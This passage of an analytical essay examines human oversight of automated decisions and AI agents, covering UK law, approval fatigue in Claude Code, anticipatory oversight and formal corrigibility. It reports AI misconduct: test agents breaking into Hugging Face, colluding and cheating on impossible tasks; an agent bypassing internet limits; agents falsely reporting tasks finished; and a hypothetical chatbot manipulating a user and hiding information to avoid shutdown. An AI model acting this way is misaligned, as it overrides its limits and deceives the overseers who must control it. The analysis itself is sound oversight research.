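Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The court in the SCHUFA ruling similarly considered how much a score determines the outcome. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count.

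The same section has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The benefits clerk with 400 files a day has that opportunity with every file. Formal control is therefore enough for the intelligence services, while other organisations need something closer to substantive control.

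An organisation that fails the British test may still be acting lawfully, because solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally legal, with stricter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

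This has the advantage that an employer can admit that software rejects applicants and offer them a review, rather than pay someone to click "approve". But it also gives employers a reason to exaggerate their staff's role. If human involvement was meaningful, the applicant is not entitled to these safeguards, so a false claim could deny her a proper human review.

Employers may not know whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is nationally, but the finding suggests that it is easy to make such decisions without realising it.

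The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO also wants recruiters to test their systems regularly and review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Monthly reviews could reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single application.

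Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted stronger protection. Its September 2026 report stated that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, added that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

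Independence in this sense is hard to achieve, because a score can influence even reviewers who are free to reject it. An employer could have reviewers assess each application before they see the score, but the medical trials offer little evidence that this improves accuracy.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It recommended an AI bill that would put duties on everyone in the supply chain. The recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

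### Four conditions for an overseer

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a more general test in 2024, drawing on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. They argued that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has:

- *causal power*, so that she can change what the system does or what happens as a result;
- *epistemic access*, meaning suitable knowledge of the system and the situation;
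- *self-control*, so that she can decide what to do and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that she actually wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce.

The first three conditions are close to what philosophers require for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues added the fourth because someone can be fully responsible for doing a job badly on purpose.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Britain |
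|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can override and stop the system, and the deployer gives them authority | Implied by "meaningful" involvement |
| Epistemic access | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Implied by "meaningful" involvement; the committee wants informed reviewers |
| Self-control | Overseers remain aware of automation bias, and the deployer supports them | Not mentioned in the statute; the committee wants independent reviewers |
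| Fitting intentions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the statute |

The missing intentions are a practical problem. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired by OpenAI to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They presumably had the knowledge and the power to grade properly, but not enough reason to. A law can hardly require overseers to care, but it could forbid employers from rewarding them with pay or promotion for quickly agreeing with the AI.

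Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. An overseer could meet all four of Sterz's conditions reasonably well and still fail by their standard, for example if the software's errors left no visible sign.

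The framework divides oversight into steps that can fail separately. To monitor a system, overseers need to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability to act and a feasible action that addresses the risk. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado failed at the first step, because they never received the reply that would have identified the plane as friendly.

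Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. *Real-time* overseers correct single outputs. *Systemic* overseers look for patterns across many outputs and can have the system redesigned or retrained. *Compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. Article 14 mostly covers people watching a system in use, while Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor it more generally. The layers are useful because a manager who sees one applicant at a time may be unable to notice that the software scores a whole group too low.

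### A hiring system, and evidence that someone oversees it

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to software that transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but she is free to ignore them. The transcription can go wrong if the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language, which makes the score unreliable and possibly discriminatory. The manager therefore gets a warning about audio quality and transcription errors. A technician monitors scores by group, a compliance officer investigates possible unfairness, and either can stop the scoring.

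This arrangement is good in principle, but Gaube and colleagues note that managers may miss problems because they have many applicants and little time. Suppose 2,000 people apply, each recording lasts 15 minutes, and the manager has 50 hours, which is enough to watch 200 recordings. If she watches the 200 with the highest scores and invites 40 of those applicants, she may have substantive control over 200 decisions, but the other 1,800 people receive a rejection that no human considered.

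In Britain, those 1,800 rejections would almost certainly count as solely automated. If they significantly affect the applicants, the employer must give the applicants the legal safeguards. In the EU, the GDPR lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of solely automated decisions, so the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If an outside company calculated the scores, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that it might be making the decisions itself. The manager's click on "reject all" should not change any of this.

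The employer could improve matters by sending her every recording with a transcription warning, whatever its score. If there were 200 of these, she would need up to 50 more hours. The remaining rejections would still be automated, but she would see the applicants whose scores were most likely to be wrong.

Training certificates and a job description that mentions "authority to override" would show that the employer had set up formal control. Several other kinds of evidence would say more about substantive control:

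- *Caseload records* showing how many recordings the manager watched and for how long. These can prove that oversight was impossible, though not that it was good.
- *Planted errors.* The provider or employer inserts 60 recordings with wrong scores, 30 too high and 30 too low, and counts how many the manager corrects. It also counts how many correct scores she overrules.
- *A blind sample.* A second manager watches 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants without seeing their scores.
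- *A stopping drill.* The technician feeds in corrupted audio without warning the others, and the employer measures how long it takes someone to halt the scoring.
- *Appraisal records* showing whether managers suffer for being slow or for disagreeing with the software.

The planted errors have to go through the whole process, including the ranking. If the employer gave the manager all 60 recordings, she might correct 50. But in the original arrangement she watches only the top 200, so the 30 applicants scored too low would probably never reach her. She could then correct at most 30 of the 60 errors, however careful she was, and none of the errors that keep a good applicant from getting an interview.

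The blind sample would help to find those people. If the second manager would have invited 4 of the 100, the software probably rejected about 72 suitable applicants out of 1,800. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 20 to 180. The second manager may also have biases of her own. Comparing applicants by first language would require a larger sample, but the technician could start by checking whether transcription errors and low scores are correlated.

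Neither the AI Act nor the British statute sets a pass mark for such tests. Until regulators set one, an employer could choose its own before seeing the results, then publish the mark and the results. The provider could run the planted-error test once, with managers from several customers, and split the cost among them. But each employer would still have to test its own arrangement, because a manager who catches most errors when she has 50 hours to review 200 recordings may catch very few if her employer gives her ten hours.

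## People supervising AI agents

With enough time, the hiring manager who never saw 1,800 rejections could open each one and decide it again. An AI agent's work is harder to divide into separate decisions like these. Suppose an accountant uses an agent to clear a backlog of invoices. The agent opens emails, matches invoices to orders, corrects the ledger and writes to customers, taking one action every ten seconds.

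If the accountant had to approve all 360 actions the agent took in an hour, and needed 20 seconds to understand each, she would need two hours. She could spend less time on routine actions. If 324 were routine and took her three seconds each, and the other 36 took a minute each, she would need about 52 minutes. She would still be supervising almost full time, and she would have only three seconds to decide whether an action was routine.

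Approving every action would also do little to prevent harm that builds up gradually. The agent might settle small disputes by offering customers a £20 discount, which is sensible in any single case. If it did this 40 times a day, the company would lose £4,000 a week, and the accountant might have approved every discount without agreeing to that total.

A person supervising an agent that corrects a ledger and emails customers has few good moments to stop it. If she halts it halfway through a correction, she may leave the ledger inconsistent, and she cannot take back an email that a customer has read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible. Close supervision also takes time, and people use agents mainly to save time.

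### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

The best data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97 per cent of these requests in August 2026.

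A high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If ten of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who refused 300 harmless commands and none of the dangerous ones would approve 97 per cent. The approval rate is therefore nearly useless unless we also know how many commands were dangerous and which ones people refused.

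Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different result, and recognising that takes less expertise than noticing a dangerous command.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a point the accountant would reach in just over eight minutes.

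Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught six of the 116 that the software missed, so having a person also review the commands it let through would have added very little in this test.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans, so some caution is appropriate. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage than a programmer with a real product would. Anthropic also reports that among sessions its safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and a model graded the sessions.

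Even so, the planted commands are much better evidence than the approval rate. They suggest that most users had formal control over each command but very little substantive control. Auto mode removes much of the formal control and seems to lose little protection. Claude Code still returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

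### How experience changes supervision

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent after ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

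These users seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which could be an improvement if they interrupt at the right moments. The figures don't show whether they do. Some may also just be adjusting the settings to their taste, a possibility Anthropic raised in the study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Evidence from code review is less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The researchers think growing workloads led reviewers to approve code by reflex. However, reviewers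 may instead have learned which tasks to give agents, leaving less to criticise. Planting errors in the code to see whether reviewers catch them could distinguish between these explanations.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Samir Passi is at the research institute Data & Society. Their argument has four steps:

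1. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while also checking the agent's plan, its actions and their possible consequences.
2. This is more than most people can keep up with, so they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and gradually loses the knowledge she would need to notice a mistake.
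4. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes her supervision worse still.

Anthropic's experiment provides good support for the second step. Evidence for the third is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The Polish colonoscopy study also supports this step, but it was observational. Using an agent also seems more likely to cause this loss of skill than overseeing one, since an expert who rechecked the work thoroughly would still be practising. The fourth step, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential loop, is a plausible prediction that nobody has yet demonstrated for agents.

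They expect some readers to object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The code reviewers' experience also suggests that people could adapt by checking less.

The remedies they propose fall into six groups:

- *Friction*: users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
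- *Fewer, better decisions*: the agent works within set limits and presents related changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- *Monitoring the overseer*: employers plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant.
- *Training*: users regularly do the task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- *Scheduling*: users take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
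- *Roles and incentives*: employers choose overseers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and drop targets that reward speed.

Mitchell and colleagues want several of these measures used together. They point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors, unlike friction, don't depend on a tired person's judgement. Judging by Anthropic's figures, breaks would help but not nearly enough, because even early in a session people refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Asking people to make fewer decisions looks more promising. The accountant could leave routine matching to the agent and approve one daily list of discounts, with the total at the bottom.

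Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. Overseers could also fake slow reviews, as insurance doctors could.

### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that most of a supervisor's work should take place before the agent starts and after it finishes. They call this *anticipatory oversight*. The supervisor first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out:

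- the purposes the agent should pursue, and their priority if they conflict;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand the matter to a person.

The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards the supervisor inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The third item is a way to get an agent to track distal reasons, which are the general plans and values that no single action reveals.

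The main example is an agent that acts as secretary to the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, writes routine replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students. The head of the group cares a lot about mentoring and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal looked wrong.

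She could now add mentoring to the agenda and tell the agent to ask her before it declines the same student twice. Baum and colleagues do not expect her to think of everything in advance. Inspection helps her find commitments she had not written down.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues also want the supervisor to answer for harm she could not have foreseen. Suppose the agenda was good and she inspected the agent's work conscientiously, but the agent still exposed a collaborator's confidential manuscript in a way nobody had anticipated. Under *strict moral answerability*, she owes the collaborator an account of what happened and why she set up the agent as she did. If she has a full justification or a good excuse, nobody should blame her.

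Maximilian Kiener argues, and the paper agrees, that a person can be answerable for harm she could not prevent when it happened, because she had a chance earlier, when she decided what precautions to take against this type of harm. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider has to answer for the harm. When both the person and the provider are answerable, each has to answer in full, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

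This would prevent a responsibility gap in one sense, since the collaborator would always have someone to ask. As the paper acknowledges, it does not determine who pays compensation. It also depends on other people keeping answerability separate from blame. An employer looking for someone to discipline might treat the supervisor's willingness to answer as an admission of fault, which would put her in a moral crumple zone.

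### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented rules and regular inspections could become a show that satisfies regulators and changes nothing. They reply that a real agenda contains reasons rather than a flat checklist, that real inspection involves looking at patterns over time, and that the supervisor remains answerable even if she did her job only for show. They concede that none of this prevents such a show, but they think it makes it possible to identify one when it occurs.

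The secretary example shows how much that depends on someone checking. Suppose the head of the group writes a thoughtful agenda and then glances at the agent's log for two minutes every Friday. Her agenda would pass the first test. The log would allow proper inspection, but it doesn't prove that she read it. Being answerable matters only once someone asks her for an explanation, and each student knows about only one declined meeting.

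Reading more of the log might not help either. If the agent handles 1,600 items in a week and 20 of them are requests from students, a random sample of 50 items will usually contain at most one of those requests. She could miss the problem even if the agent declined 12 of the 20. A table of refusals by type of correspondent would reveal it. But if she had never thought of students as a group to protect, she might not ask for that table, so the software should break down refusals in several ways by default.

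The reply is therefore too optimistic unless somebody tests whether the inspection works. A colleague could insert a troubling pattern into a copy of the log and see whether the head of the group finds it. An agenda that hasn't changed after tens of thousands of items would also suggest neglect, though it wouldn't prove it.

Baum and colleagues accept that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents if current software cannot follow such an agenda reliably or cannot produce records a person can inspect. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A supervisor who read only those reports would not have known that the tasks were unfinished.

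The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, takes a similar but more practical approach. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access before using it, and require a person's approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. The framework is easier for a company to apply than a theory of reasons, and it addresses organisations, whereas Baum and colleagues mostly consider one person supervising her own agents. But a checkpoint for irreversible actions would not have helped the students, because each refusal was minor and easy to reverse.

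### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators are from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

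On paper, OpenAI's staff were in control throughout. They had set the limits and could stop the tests at any time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what they noticed and did:

| 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test were using an internal service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
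| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of that service | Took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

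In late May, another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

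The staff had authority and quite a lot of information, but nobody put the information together in time. Agents first reached the internet in this episode on 8 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests 12 days later. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

Rules set in advance were not enough either. The agents had instructions to use only one intended method, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents knew the attack was outside their task. Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure, where the software does not keep the agent within the agenda. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many agents tasks that were probably impossible, which led them to look for ways to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up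 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Removing the impossible tasks beforehand might have prevented more harm than having someone watch the agents work.

The conditions were unusual, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how companies supervise their own tests than about agents in ordinary offices.

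People also could not inspect the records afterwards without help. One person reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would need more than 14 working weeks, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

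OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company estimates in hindsight that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The 30-minute rule is a clear improvement on June's arrangement because staff who are uncertain now pause the test instead of letting it continue. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service, so under the new rule they should have paused the test. The rule will be harder to follow if most alerts are harmless. Each pause delays research, and staff who see dozens of false alarms may start dismissing alerts as quickly as Claude Code's users approved commands.

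## What the weapons debate teaches alignment research

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers and participants in the autonomous weapons debate have run into several of the same problems but usually describe them in different words.

The tracking condition, that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, resembles alignment itself. The ability to stop or correct a system resembles *corrigibility*, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. On their account, a corrigible system

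- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Alignment researchers worried that a capable system might resist correction, because a system with a long-term goal is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and its goal stays the same.

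Tracing has no equivalent on this list. A system could be perfectly corrigible even if nobody at the company that built it understood it or accepted responsibility for what it did. Alignment researchers could usefully borrow the tracing condition from the control debate.

### A chatbot that always shuts down when asked

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn part of corrigibility into mathematics. Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It decides whether to influence the user's wish to stop, and later whether to obey if she asks it to shut down. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

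- *Obedience.* If the user asked for a shutdown, the system would shut down completely, along with any other agents it had created. In symbols, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is her request and *S* = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" extends the condition to requests she would not normally make.
- *Vigilance.* The system ensures that the user asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would, given what she can observe, be worse for her on average than stopping.
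- *Caution.* Shutting down would leave the user no worse off, on average, than a neutral value of zero. This prevents the system from making itself indispensable so that nobody dares to stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that if a system meets all three, its expected value to the user is at least zero.

Suppose an evening with a chatbot is worth 1 to a student if she has nothing else to do, and −4 if she has an exam the next morning. Both kinds of evening are equally likely, and switching the chatbot off is worth 0. If she judges for herself, she switches it off before exams, and the average evening is worth ½. Now suppose that before exams the chatbot tells her she has studied enough, and she believes it half the time. She then leaves it on when she shouldn't on a quarter of all evenings, so the average falls to ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−4) = −½. She would be better off without the chatbot, even though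 it shuts down whenever she asks.

*Utility indifference*, a design meant to make shutdown safe, gives a system a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing the request. Carey and Everitt show that such a system may obey every shutdown request and still manipulate the user. It plans its early actions as if the request will never come, so the design does not stop it from misleading the user when that helps with its task.

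Carey and Everitt's definition also allows a system to keep the user uninformed. Suppose a free evening is now worth 4 and an exam evening −1, and the chatbot hides the calendar reminder that would have told the student about her exam. The average evening is worth 1.5, so if she doesn't know which kind it is, she has no reason to stop, and she counts as vigilant. With the reminder, she would stop before exams and average 2. The chatbot meets all three conditions while withholding something she would want to know. The definition rules out withholding information to avoid shutdown only if continuing would be bad on average for someone who knows as little as she does, although Carey and Everitt write that such a system cannot do this. Article 36 wanted more for weapons operators, who were supposed to have information about the target whatever the average result.

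Carey and Everitt also define *shutdown alignment*, which means that a system shuts down whenever that would be better for the user, whether or not she asks. A chatbot can qualify even if it manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. It gets the right result every time, but it would fail her completely if she valued being obeyed. Like the triage software that ranks patients correctly but that nobody can switch off, the chatbot tracks people's reasons without giving them control.

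### Authority without information

The student had full authority over the chatbot, and the Patriot crew had authority to hold their fire, but neither had the information to use that authority well. For alignment research, this means that an off switch can at most make a system obedient, and that vigilance requires separate work.

The one exception, as Carey and Everitt point out, is that a person can be vigilant with any amount of information, because she can always ask for a shutdown. Someone who understands nothing about a system can therefore still prevent it from doing harm, if she is willing to go without it. This offers some reassurance when the people in charge of an AI system have little to lose by stopping it, but much less when their company is about to sell it.

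The exception also calls for caution, since stopping is not always safe. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI system that runs an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. So designers who want people to be able to stop a system they don't understand should first make sure that stopping it is safe and causes little disruption.

### Testing the pair

In the formal account, shutdown instructability is a property of the system and the human together, so the chatbot could pass with a student who ignores flattery and fail with her roommate. A coding agent that accepts every refusal is obedient, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which a test of the agent alone would not have revealed.

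The lesson is sound, but Carey and Everitt's standard is too strict to use as a pass mark. It requires vigilance with probability one, which no tired reviewer can provide. They prove that any weaker requirement allows some situation in which the user comes to harm because she failed to control the system. They acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how close to perfect vigilance is close enough in practice.

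A result for one pair also goes out of date. An army may keep the same missile system for decades, but AI companies often replace a model within months, and the new one may make different mistakes. People change too. As reviewers gain experience, they approve more of the code that agents write. A company would therefore have to repeat the test for each major model and periodically in between.

### Stopping a training run, withholding a model

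In 2019 the states in the UN weapons talks agreed on 11 guiding principles. One of them, quoted in Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022), allows for people to interact with a weapon "at various stages of the life cycle". The early stages may matter even more for AI, because a model can do harm before any customer has it. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

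OpenAI used this kind of control several times in 2026. In August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

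These decisions probably prevented a larger number of risky actions than any number of people approving commands could have. Withholding a model keeps it from every customer at once, and nobody has to stay alert for that to work. But both pauses followed incidents, so they only limited further harm. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop a company from using it internally. For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that came earlier and could block even internal use.

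OpenAI made all these decisions itself and could reverse them. Outside pressure has since grown. In November, California sued the company over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Weapons campaigners would also warn against relying on early control alone. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, notes that on the broadest reading of human control, an engineer exercises some control by writing targeting code, even if the weapon then makes every decision in battle alone. A company could similarly describe its training choices as human control over whatever its AI agents do later. Early control is worth having, but it doesn't mean that anyone can intervene when the system encounters a situation its developers never considered.

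### Words that everyone can accept

The weapons debate also shows that a standard can win support without settling much. In 2018 the chair of the UN talks listed the terms delegations used for the human role. The table, which Kakko reproduces, has four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which combine to make 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving minimum indispensable extent of human participation".

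Kakko still defends the phrase "meaningful human control" because it establishes that pressing a button is not enough. Holland Michel thinks the phrase has become an obstacle, because some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger and others a network of engineers and commanders. He also finds it too passive, since an operator could have a chain of command and a kill switch and never have to use either. He prefers "mindful" control, where the operator is attentive and makes a deliberate judgement. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the operator had trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

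This would be a useful question for investigators, but "mindful" also has problems. An operator can pay full attention to a screen that shows wrong information. Holland Michel says it is impossible to rush a mindful act, yet a crew that believes a missile is a minute away has to act quickly. He concedes that it may be too late to replace "meaningful", but offers mindfulness at least as a way to judge whether control is meaningful.

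In 2016, Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, proposed as a different remedy that the existing laws of war set a minimum for "meaningful human control". She argued that the phrase was popular partly because nobody had agreed on what it required. Under her proposal, governments should not interpret it in a way that weakens the protection civilians already have. This leaves a lot open but rules out some bad interpretations, such as a requirement for human approval that makes a defensive weapon worse at protecting civilians.

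AI companies' promises about outside evaluators would benefit from a similar minimum. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Both companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

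OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes how its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. The team will have "scoped rules of access".

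*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because these assessors do not have an employee's access. OpenAI presented the plan as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. The arrangement may therefore satisfy the accord's vague promise while breaking Altman's more specific one. An outsider can notice the shortfall in access even though "employee-level access" is not a very precise term.

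A minimum should cover what evaluators may report as well as what they may access. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may explain how each restriction limits their conclusions. This right is valuable because without it readers could assume that evaluators who found nothing had been able to look everywhere.

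Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account. If the fear is real, an evaluator working in the company's offices could still learn less than a trusted colleague would.

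Financial ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A reasonable minimum standard for an "independent evaluator" would include that rule, access to training as well as finished models, and the right to publish bad findings and the limits of the evaluation.

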